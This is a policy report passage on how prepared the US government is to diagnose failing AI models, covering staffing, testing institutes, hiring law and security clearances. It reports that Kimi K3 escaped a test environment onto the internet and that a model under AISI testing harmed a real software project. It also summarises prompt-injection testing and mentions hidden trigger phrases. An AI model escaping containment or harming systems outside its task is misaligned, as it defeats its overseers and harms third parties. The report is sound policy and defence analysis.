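But the fault may lie in the model itself. Perhaps a certain phrase triggers the behavior, or the company has released a new version that sometimes ignores its instructions. Investigators then have to vary the inputs systematically, compare versions and run enough trials to rule out chance. They may also need access to the model's internal workings, which the developer normally controls. If someone is using a model to plan cyberattacks or make a biological weapon, the team also needs experts in those fields to judge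 how much the model helps.

The public evidence supports only rough judgments about which recruits could do this.

| Group | Evidence of skills or work | Likely use in an AI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| AI talent surge | About 250 hires for varied AI-related work | Unknown, and many may have left |
| Homeland Security AI Corps | AI trials in cybersecurity, immigration and infrastructure | Judging misuse in those areas, if the staff are still there |
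| Tech Force engineers and data analysts | Technical tests and interviews | Repairing an agency's own AI tools and tracing its records |
| War Force engineers | Some may have deployed frontier models | Repairing military AI tools, perhaps spotting unusual model behavior |
| Managers on leave from companies | Senior engineering experience, possibly at an AI developer | Possibly diagnosing a model, but with conflicts of interest |
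| CyberCorps graduates | Entry-level cyber training | Helping to contain an AI-assisted cyberattack |

None of these groups has publicly demonstrated that it can diagnose a frontier model. The company managers are perhaps the most promising, but there are few of them, and a manager from a partner company may have worked on databases or online payments. Some younger recruits may have tested models at university or in an earlier job, but the entrance tests were not designed to find them.

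Soon after the launch, LawAI argued that testing and monitoring AI models would fit the Tech Force's broad purpose, even though the program did not list such work. The Commerce Department's testing center already does it. LawAI added that these projects might attract better recruits, because they offer national security experience that is hard to get outside government. OPM could add a model-testing exercise for applicants who want such work, which would cost little compared with two years of a GS-14 salary.

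The government would also need a way to call Tech Force recruits together in an emergency. The first Tech Force posting lists drug tests, background checks and travel as possible conditions of employment, but it does not mention a duty to be on call, which Epidemic Intelligence Service officers have. The recruits are full-time employees spread across many agencies, so they do not yet form a standing corps. A proposed part-time Tech Force Reserve would be a separate body. If one in twenty of the 500 engineers had real experience testing models, the government would already employ 25 such people, but it would have to identify them and persuade each agency head to release them before it could use them.

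## Government institutes that test advanced AI

The US Tech Force recruits mostly software engineers. Specialists who test frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, are much rarer. The best-known American group of them works in a Commerce Department center with a budget of $10 million a year. The center's British counterpart has about eight times the budget and more than 100 technical staff. In July 2026 the two bodies together assessed a new Chinese model within a week of its release, which is fast enough to be useful in some emergencies. But working out why a model already in use has started to do harm is harder than testing a new one, and there is much less evidence that either body could do it within days.

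### The American center and its three names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that people had for too long used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

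The center has many tasks for its size, but emergency response is not listed among them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it makes voluntary testing agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones, checks adversaries' models for backdoors, helps develop voluntary standards, and represents the United States abroad against regulation it considers burdensome.

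In late 2025 the center had just over 20 staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that some have since left and that the center's budget is $10 million. That is about $500,000 per person, though it presumably has to cover computing as well as salaries.

### How a small team tests a model

In April 2026 the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. DeepSeek's own results showed it matching American models that were about two months old. On May 1 the center reported that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). The center had chosen its tests before seeing any results, and two of them used material that DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained on.

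To combine nine tests into one score, the center borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question:

chance of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. The center's statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and the center reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 (10^(460/400)), so on a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

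A score like this would help early in an emergency. Officials who learn that criminals are using an unfamiliar model could quickly see which known models it resembles. But the score is little help in explaining why a particular model has malfunctioned, because it averages over hundreds of unrelated tasks.

Some of the center's other tests are closer to what an emergency would require. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese open-weight model, the staff downloaded the model and ran it on rented cloud servers. They hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether an attacker could hijack the model while it worked for someone else. They tried 31 publicly known attacks, none of which worked, and then used a program that kept generating new ones. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the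 American models.

The staff also sent 30 openly malicious cyber requests to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on software and stated no bad intent. An investigator who suspected that someone was misusing a model would want to know which kinds of requests it refuses.

All of these tests gave the model an input and recorded what it did, and none examined its internal workings. They would probably catch a common fault but could easily miss a hidden trigger phrase.

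### What early access adds

The center can test open-weight models without permission, but it needs developers to give it access to closed ones. In May 2026 it announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, first made in 2024, continued in revised form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center can also get versions of these models with some of their safeguards switched off. It used such versions of American models in its comparisons with GLM-5.2 to measure what they could do, including tasks they would normally refuse.

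A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second, more formal route. A developer can choose to give the government a "covered frontier model", which has advanced cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing.

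The order puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of this process, rather than the center. It gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through NIST. But Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes the center as playing a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, so the center will probably be given some of the work.

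Thirty days is enough for a fairly thorough assessment. The center finished its GLM-5.2 report 22 days after the model came out. Staffing is the bigger constraint. Twenty staff working only on assessments would provide 420 person-days in a month of 21 working days. If all five companies with agreements submitted a model that month, each model would get 84 person-days, or about four people for the month. The real figure would be lower because some staff must do other jobs.

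Early access helps in an emergency mainly because the team can finish the slow steps beforehand. By the time the company releases the model, the testers have working accounts, know whom to call there, and have a record of how the model normally behaves. If it later starts giving a hospital strange answers, they can repeat their earlier tests and look for changes. The company can also fix the problems testers find before anyone outside can exploit them.

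The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part in the arrangement, that the government may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find some risks. The order also provides no new money. It selects models by their cyber capabilities, so it could miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but unusually helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The center's own agreements might still cover such a model.

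The order also doesn't guarantee investigators special access after a release, which is when most emergencies would happen. The government would then have to rely on a company's goodwill, the center's separate agreements or other legal powers.

### The halt to public reports

A week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described this as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees.

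There is a good argument for some secrecy. Criminals could learn which model to use from a report that a certain model can break into corporate networks, and the report may also reveal the extent of the government's own testing. The order classifies the new cyber tests.

Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let the center keep publishing where possible. He argued that its reports help outside researchers and companies improve their own tests and help American businesses learn of security flaws in Chinese models. Publication also lets other experts catch mistakes. When the center and DeepSeek's developer reached different answers, anyone could read how the center reached its own and judge which answer was right.

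The halt was partial. The center published its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and the joint assessment with the British on July 23, both with results for American models. But its output had narrowed. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained in August that the center no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president had directed it to study the subject in his own AI plan. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on it. By November, the Associated Press reported that the center had stopped publishing its research.

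### Directors and the White House

The center has also struggled to keep a leader. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the post after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman then became acting head while remaining director of NIST, and the center still had no permanent director in early November.

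Meanwhile, control was moving toward the White House. On October 12 Reuters relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official told The Information that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. Budd addressed his letter to Kratsios and Cairncross and only copied Lutnick, which fits that account.

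On November 8 the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

A White House official told The Information that the administration wanted the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for this. Some outsiders told the Associated Press that the move could also bring the center more attention and perhaps more money.

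Critics worry that politics could influence the center's judgments on subjects like cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped the government would rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. These fears are hard to confirm or dismiss because publication has halted, and outsiders might never know if the center found a serious flaw in an American model and the White House preferred to keep it quiet.

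A short route to the White House is mostly an advantage in an emergency, because a tester who finds something dangerous needs to reach people who can act on it the same day. An informal route is riskier, because staff may get conflicting instructions from the Commerce Department and the White House and have no written rule for which to follow.

Like the US Digital Service before its conversion, the center has little legal protection. A draft from the House Science Committee (June 2026) would require the Commerce Department to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST. Such a law would give the center duties that a president could not simply cancel, though the White House could still influence its work.

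### The British institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. It says it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. It can also award more than £15 million in research grants, which lets it direct work by outside researchers.

| | United States (CAISSI) | United Kingdom (AISI) |
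|---|---|---|
| Staff | Slightly over 20 in total (late 2025) | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Annual budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Computing | Rented cloud servers | Priority access to public supercomputers |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary cooperation with companies |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

AISI has recruited from AI companies, universities and nonprofit laboratories. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, who runs the institute, was previously the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) describes a team drawn from around the world. Recruiting internationally is harder for American agencies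 when a job requires a security clearance.

Pay alone doesn't explain the difference in recruitment. AISI's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including a special allowance for technical skills. The top of that range is no higher than what the Tech Force pays its early-career recruits. Researchers probably join AISI for access to unreleased models and large computers, well-known colleagues and stable research leadership. The American center can also offer unreleased models, but the loss of two directors in four months and a ban on publishing must make it less attractive to scientists.

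Some evidence suggests that AISI's testers find more vulnerabilities than the American center's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* compared the safety documents that companies publish when they release new models. OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, but none that the American center found. This doesn't prove that the center found nothing, because the companies write these documents and the center may have reported some findings privately. But the center has about a fifth of AISI's staff, so it would be surprising if it found as much.

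AISI is not independent of politicians either. It sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer considers these links a strength because they give the institute influence over other agencies and regulators. Critics of the American arrangement therefore seem to have a stronger case against its secrecy and unclear authority than against its closeness to the head of government. AISI publishes regularly. Its posts from May and June 2026 include a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee and a test of whether they admit to being AI.

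The American center ran many of its DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 tests with Inspect, free testing software that AISI developed. Shared software would help the two bodies work together in an emergency, since each could rerun the other's tests without rewriting them.

### The European Union and South Korea

The European Union has given its testers more legal power. The AI Act of 2024 allows the European Commission to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose AI models, to evaluate the models itself and to fine companies that break the rules. The law set August 2026 as the start of this enforcement. It also requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay, so officials should learn of them even when a company would prefer to keep them private.

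The Commission's AI Office does this work. The Commission has put the office's staff at more than 125, which looks similar to AISI's. But that total includes lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also has to administer a large law, so the number who could diagnose a failing model must be much smaller.

South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff, closer to the size of the American center. Institutes this small can specialize and share results. AISI, for instance, agreed in May 2026 to exchange research findings with its Australian counterpart. But all of these institutes would be short of people if one widely used model failed in every country at once.

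### How fast the testers worked in 2026

Three assessments give an idea of speed.

| Model | Released | Assessment finished | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | April | May 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16 | July 8 (22 days later) | July 17 (31 days later) |
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | By July 23 | July 23 (7 days later) |

The center worked alone on the first two but with others on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to let people download it by July 27. Until then the company could still change or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. The results came out on July 23, four days before the planned download date.

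The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. In the first, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In the second, it had to turn known flaws in web browser software into working attacks. It did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

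It was useful to know within a week that Kimi K3 could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network without help, but was well behind the strongest models. To work this quickly, the testers narrowed the assessment. They ran only a selection of cyber tests, partly because of how the model was hosted, and based their estimate of its overall cyber skill on a single benchmark.

The assessment also gave no warning that Kimi K3 might escape from a testing environment. According to Khanna's letter, it did so in August and got onto the open internet. A researcher who reported the escape said the model pursued its goal by any means necessary. The July tests measured how well Kimi K3 could attack a system when asked to, but not whether it would leave a testing environment without being asked.

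The center took nine days to publish its fuller assessment of GLM-5.2 after finishing the work. This delay would matter less in an emergency, because officials could read the findings immediately.

In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing took harmful actions against a real software project outside the test. AISI published an analysis in October, after replaying the scenario and comparing different models, which is the right way to find a cause. Its staff must have known the basic facts long before then, but three months is a more realistic guide than one week to how long a full explanation of a model's behavior can take. AISI also had the advantage of having set up the test itself. Investigators at a bank or a power company would first have to find out which model was running, what it had access to and whether anyone had kept records.

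### Other experts the US government could use

The NSA is probably the most important of the other groups. It has an AI Security Center, and in a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president directed the NSA's director to work with industry through that center to protect advanced AI and data centers. The work could include joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSA staff already hold clearances, so using them avoids one of the longest delays in bringing in experts. But the agency doesn't generally publish its staff numbers, and outsiders cannot tell how many of its people know AI models well and how many specialize in computer security.

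The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers check the NSA's work. These centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are private or university-run bodies that work mainly for one government sponsor. They have secure buildings, experience with AI and cybersecurity, and limits on outside work that keep them from depending on AI companies for money.

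Using research centers as extra assessors is a promising idea for emergencies as well as for routine testing. The centers already have contracts with the Defense Department, so an agency could in principle give them a task without hiring anyone. The federation admits that an extra assessor would add time and cost. In an emergency, it would be better for the research center to work alongside the NSA from the start than to check the NSA's conclusions afterwards.

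Scientists at the Energy Department's national laboratories know how nuclear weapons work, and some study dangerous materials or germs. They could therefore judge whether a model's instructions for making a weapon would work, which AI specialists usually cannot do. Contractors run nearly all of these laboratories, so most of the scientists are not strictly in-house experts. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has program managers who know the field but mostly pays others to do the research.

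CISA, which normally helps civilian agencies and companies under cyberattack, is in worse condition. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If criminals used an AI model to attack hospitals, CISA would be the natural agency to help the hospitals while someone else examined the model.

Since October there has also been a body that could coordinate all of them, the Super Intelligence Force. President Trump announced it the week after meeting the leaders of the largest American AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'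 led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). One of its four leaders is Scott Kupor, whose personnel office runs the Tech Force and could help find recruits with the right skills.

The members named so far are senior officials, so the force adds people who can make decisions but nobody who can test a model. The force could still be very useful if it settled in advance who takes the first call and which agency leads.

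### Testing and emergency response

An episode in June 2026 shows why that first call matters. The government barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable and Mythos models, and the company disabled them. The restrictions followed research whose meaning was disputed. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) reports that the head of a cybersecurity company insisted the work was for defense and was not a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards). *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Amazon had concerns about the safety of Anthropic's models, its government contact was Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

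Bessent may have been a sensible person to call, since one of Axios's sources said that companies and infrastructure operators trust him. But a Treasury secretary cannot judge whether research shows a dangerous flaw. He needs technical staff, known to him before any such call, who can repeat the experiment within hours and explain the result to him in plain language.

Testing prepares people for part of emergency response. The testers know the models, have the software and can tell a surprising result from an ordinary one. But an emergency differs from a scheduled test in several ways.

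| | Scheduled test | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Chosen by the testers | Unknown at first, and may change |
| Model | Identified and usually intact | May be altered, copied or hard to identify |
| Time | Weeks | Hours or days |
| Setting | The testers' own servers | Someone else's systems, still in use |
| Result | A report | Advice on whether to shut something down |

If 20 people at the center worked around the clock in three shifts, six or seven would be on duty at a time, and all testing of new models would stop. They would also need help with the affected systems from cyber responders or engineers who know how the hospital or power company works. With 100 technical staff, AISI could keep about 33 people on duty at a time, or put 20 on each shift and leave 40 for its normal work.

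Outside the NSA and other secret agencies, the US government directly employs perhaps 45 AI experts who could diagnose a frontier model. The center has about 20, and the Tech Force might have another 25, though that number is a guess. The secret agencies could add a few people or a few hundred. Not all of the 45 would be free or suitable, and the Tech Force engineers have no duty to come. If the center could release half of its experts and agencies released a third of the Tech Force engineers, about 18 people would be available in the first days.

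Eighteen good people could handle one contained incident, such as a faulty model in a single agency, especially if the developer cooperated. Britain could probably handle two or three. Neither government could investigate several models in many places at once without borrowing experts from companies and universities, and the American government would need to borrow them much sooner.

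## How fast outside AI experts can legally be brought into government

Several US laws let a federal agency borrow AI experts from companies and universities, but the paperwork usually takes months. Even an agency that appoints and clears people beforehand can't finish checking them for conflicts of interest until it knows which company's model is involved.

*Building AI surge capacity*, a November 2025 study by the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, is the most detailed guide to these laws. It draws on statutes, regulations, and interviews with officials and outside experts. For each legal route, it covers who may serve, what work they may do, who pays and how long hiring takes. It is limited to US citizens and the faster routes.

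The time estimates are the weakest part of the study. The three-to-six-month figure comes from guidance on a single route, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The publisher of that guidance thought another route would probably take about as long. None of the estimates is based on an actual AI emergency.

The law seems to have changed little since then. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered the AI reserve and told agencies to use their special hiring and pay powers to recruit AI specialists, but it created no new powers. An OPM rule that took effect in March 2026 amended the regulations containing Schedule A, but it concerns career employees who influence policy, not temporary technical experts.

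### Loans, appointments and contracts

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets agencies borrow people from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers if they have worked there for at least 90 days. For-profit companies cannot lend anyone, and independent researchers don't qualify. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, could probably send an evaluator, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind could not.

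The agency and the lender negotiate who pays, and a charity can cover the cost through the lender. The borrowed expert may lead a project but may not supervise federal employees. Lawyers on both sides have to settle an agreement, and the agency has to certify that the lender is eligible. The agency can certify a lender only once it has a candidate from that organization, but the certification is permanent and other agencies may be able to rely on it. One early loan from each important nonprofit could therefore speed up later ones. The lender can end the loan at any time, so a university that agreed in a quiet year could back out during an emergency.

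An agency can hire someone from a company by appointing them as an expert or consultant. These appointees may not do the work of the agency's regular employees, fill staff shortages or supervise anyone. The first restriction might make it hard for the Commerce Department's testing center to appoint an outsider to evaluate models, because its staff already do that work. Perversely, an agency with no AI specialists could appoint the same person easily.

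Expert appointments can continue indefinitely if the person works only when needed. The expert may also waive federal pay and keep drawing a company salary. Hiring could be fast, but each agency must check that the job stays within the legal limits, and some have little experience with such hires. The Federal Trade Commission had only nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal year 2021, and its inspector general found that it had no documented process for recruiting them.

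Schedule A, which the US Tech Force uses, is a collection of separate powers. Four of them could help in an AI emergency:

- An agency with a critical hiring need can appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment once, up to 60 days in any 12 months.
- It can take on scientific and technical experts for temporary, occasional consultation.
- It can appoint university faculty for up to 130 working days a year.
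- It can set up an exchange program with industry, with appointments of up to four years.

Company employees can generally be hired under any of these powers except the faculty one. The government pays the full salary. The Institute for Law & AI thinks an agency could use the critical-need power within days or a couple of weeks, because it requires few steps. OPM can also add new categories without asking Congress, so it could create one for AI emergencies.

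Special Government Employee status is a designation an agency can add to an appointment, not a separate way of hiring. The agency must estimate in good faith, before the person starts, that they will serve no more than 130 days in the next 365. If an emergency unexpectedly lasts longer, the person keeps the status for the rest of that year. The main benefit is that the person's outside employer may keep paying their normal salary, even for days when the government also pays them.

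Agencies can also buy help through a standing contract that doesn't fix the amount of work in advance. The agency then requests specific work under the agreed terms by issuing a task order. The study's interviewees estimated that a task order takes weeks, or one to two months at most. Setting up the contract usually takes several months or more, and choosing a vendor under the normal rules can take up to two years. In an urgent case, an agency may skip full competition, and a rival company's protest does not stop the work.

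An "other transaction" agreement avoids many of the normal contracting rules. Agencies used them to develop COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. But they are meant for research and prototypes, so an agency probably could not use one just to hire a team of investigators. Only some departments can sign these agreements, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, and the Commerce Department, which houses the testing center, is not one of them.

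| Route | Open to company staff? | Main limit | Who pays | Time if started in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA loan | No | Lender can withdraw | Agency, lender or both | 3–6 months, sometimes a year |
| Expert or consultant | Yes | No regular employees' work | Agency, or the employer if the expert waives pay | Possibly short, often months |
| Schedule A | Mostly | Varies, 60 days a year for critical needs | Agency | Weeks or months |
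| Task order under a standing contract | Yes | No decisions reserved for officials | Agency pays the contractor | Weeks, up to two months |
| Other transaction agreement | Yes | Research and prototypes | Negotiable | Can exceed an ordinary contract |

### A researcher needed on Monday

Suppose a widely used AI model starts behaving dangerously, and an agency wants a particular safety researcher to start on Monday. She is a US citizen, works for a rival AI company, owns shares in it and has never held a security clearance. Her employer is for-profit, so the agency can't use an IPA loan, but it can appoint her as an expert or under Schedule A.

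An outside expert's security clearance may take longer than her appointment. Jones reports in *DCSA Processing Times* that Top Secret clearances took an average of 205 days across the government in late 2025. For Secret clearances, the government first published a figure of 104 days and later 92 for the same quarter, without explaining the change. Access to the most closely held intelligence requires a further review, and the Institute for Law & AI estimates that the whole process takes at least six months and often a year or more.

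The totals below use 104 days for a Secret clearance and 180 to 365 days for the highest level. The 14 days for ethics review and all the figures in the last column are assumptions.

| Step | Secret clearance | Highest clearance | Everything possible done beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 90–180 days | 90–180 days | 1 day to call her up and get her released |
| Clearance | 104 days | 180–365 days | 0 days |
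| Ethics review | 14 days | 14 days | 1 day to check the companies involved |
| Onboarding | 21 days | 21 days | 2 days for access, travel and briefing |
| Total | 229–319 days | 305–580 days | 4 days |

If the agency starts from nothing, bringing in an outside expert takes about 8 to 10 months if the job requires a Secret clearance, or 10 to 19 months if it requires the highest clearance. These totals are somewhat too high if the steps overlap. If the agency could run the appointment, clearance and ethics review at the same time, the total would be the longest of the three plus onboarding. For a Secret clearance, that is 125 to 201 days, which is still at least four months.

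A determined agency could do much better by using the critical-need power and giving her an interim clearance. LawAI notes that political appointees have sometimes received clearances within weeks or even days. If everything went well, she might start within three or four weeks. But some agencies restrict interim clearances so heavily that the holder can do little useful work, and officials cannot give everyone top priority.

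An outside expert could help sooner with work that involves no secrets. Officials turned down the HealthCare.gov engineers' offer to work unpaid, but the general ban on unpaid service has an exception for emergencies involving the protection of life or property. An agency's lawyers might therefore accept a few days of free help if, for example, an AI model was disrupting hospitals.

If everything possible were done beforehand, she could start useful work by Friday. Her employer could still refuse to release her. The agency might also find that another department had sponsored her clearance. Departments are supposed to accept each other's clearances, but the transfer can take weeks or months. A reserve could reduce the risk of this delay by testing transfers before an emergency.

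Companies and agencies can make such preparations, at least on a small scale. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Anthropic AI specialists with security clearances already work at the National Security Agency, where they help evaluate and secure commercial models.

### Why clearances take so long

The government is investigating applicants faster, but many still wait months for a decision. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), which tracks government vetting, puts the average investigation at 44 days for Secret clearances and 57 for Top Secret. Those are the fastest times in over a decade, though they leave out the slowest tenth of cases. According to DiMolfetta's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (2026), an official at the agency that conducts most investigations says it is using AI to cut some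 checks from months to hours.

For employees of defense contractors, however, the total time to get a security clearance has been rising. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in late 2025.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
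| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

More than half the wait for a security clearance comes after the investigation, while officials decide whether to grant it. Even if AI cut the investigation time to zero, an applicant for Top Secret would still wait 146 days. Hiring more people to make these decisions would probably shorten the wait more than using AI to speed up investigations.

GAO found that much of the data reported to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 underestimated how long clearances took.

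The delays already affect agencies that would respond to an AI emergency. In September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

Faster processing would not help researchers who are ineligible for a clearance. These include non-citizens, who received 59 percent of AI-related doctorates from American universities in 2022. The government can sometimes give non-citizens limited access, but it would also be sensible to plan which parts of an investigation could stay unclassified so that they could contribute.

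Agencies also often reject applicants who have used an illegal drug within the past year, including marijuana in states that allow it. Their rules on older use vary widely, so one agency may clear a researcher whom another would reject. The Institute for Law & AI proposes consistent standards and more waivers for people with rare skills. That seems reasonable for past use, especially since many of these researchers already handle their employers' most valuable secrets.

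Money is a smaller obstacle. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 500 experts in advance would cost about $2.5 million.

### Shares and conflicts of interest

Under federal ethics rules, shares and options that AI companies give employees can create a conflict of interest as soon as the company grants them, even if the employee cannot sell them for years. Someone taking a permanent government job might agree to sell, but few people would do so for two weeks of service, and many cannot sell shares they don't fully own yet.

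Special Government Employee status lets the researcher keep her salary and any shares her company hands over early so that she can sell them. But federal criminal law still bars her from personally taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances or her employer's. If the failing model belonged to her company, she would need a waiver to work on it, which agencies grant case by case. If it belonged to a competitor, her company might gain if the model were withdrawn, so ethics lawyers would have to examine the facts.

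Some restrictions also outlast the appointment. An expert could never represent anyone before the government on a specific matter, such as a research program, if she had played a substantial part in it as an official. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology interprets this rule cautiously and tells returning staff that they may not work on the same matter at all. A researcher could reasonably hesitate to serve in government for a week if she might have to give up a line of research afterward.

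The Institute for Law & AI argues that short service leaves less opportunity for abuse, and that agencies can keep outside experts away from sensitive information and decisions. This argument is persuasive for technical work that other people can check, such as reproducing a fault. It is much weaker for a decision like whether to take a competitor's product offline, which an expert could make in an afternoon and which could be worth billions of dollars. Agencies should let outsiders with shares do checkable technical work but not make decisions like that.

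Hiring the researcher through a contractor would avoid most of the personal conflict rules, which generally apply only to government employees. She would still own the same shares and have the same reasons to favor her employer, so an agency that chose this route to save time would need its own safeguards. Agencies must also prevent a contractor from using its position to win other contracts.

### Choosing experts and getting them released

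Federal personnel offices often judge candidates by their degrees, but some highly skilled AI researchers don't have advanced ones. A recruiter may also be unable to tell an expert in jailbreaks from an expert in corrupted training data. The government's own AI specialists are best able to judge candidates, but they would be busiest during an emergency.

Agencies can do much of the selection before an emergency. In June 2026 Kupor told them that OPM had 3,529 qualified candidates ready to hire, 1,829 of them in technology. OPM chose these people for ordinary jobs, not to diagnose AI models, but a smaller list for emergencies could work the same way.

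Employers' interests make it harder to bring in outside experts. A company unconnected with the emergency has little to gain from lending its best people and may need them to check its own models. The company whose model failed has much stronger reasons to help, because it wants to limit the damage to its reputation and perhaps its legal liability. The company most willing to lend experts may therefore have the most serious conflict of interest. Its engineers are still essential, but the agency also needs someone independent to check their explanation of the failure.

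### Decisions reserved for officials

The government would need its own experts even if it had unlimited money for contractors, because federal rules reserve "inherently governmental" work for officials. Such work includes using discretion or making value judgments on the government's behalf. A contractor may investigate why a model is failing, recommend a remedy and carry it out, but an official must decide whether to accept the recommendation.

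Suppose a contractor advises an agency to shut down an AI system that processes disability claims. The shutdown might stop a serious error but delay payments to thousands of people. An official who doesn't understand the evidence can only accept or reject the advice blindly, and if they accept it, the contractor has in effect made the decision.

To guard against this, the White House budget office requires agencies to have employees with enough expertise to evaluate a contractor's work and develop alternatives. Agencies must also decide in advance how officials will review the contractor's important decisions, and supervise closely when one contractor judges another, as the HealthCare.gov rescuers did.

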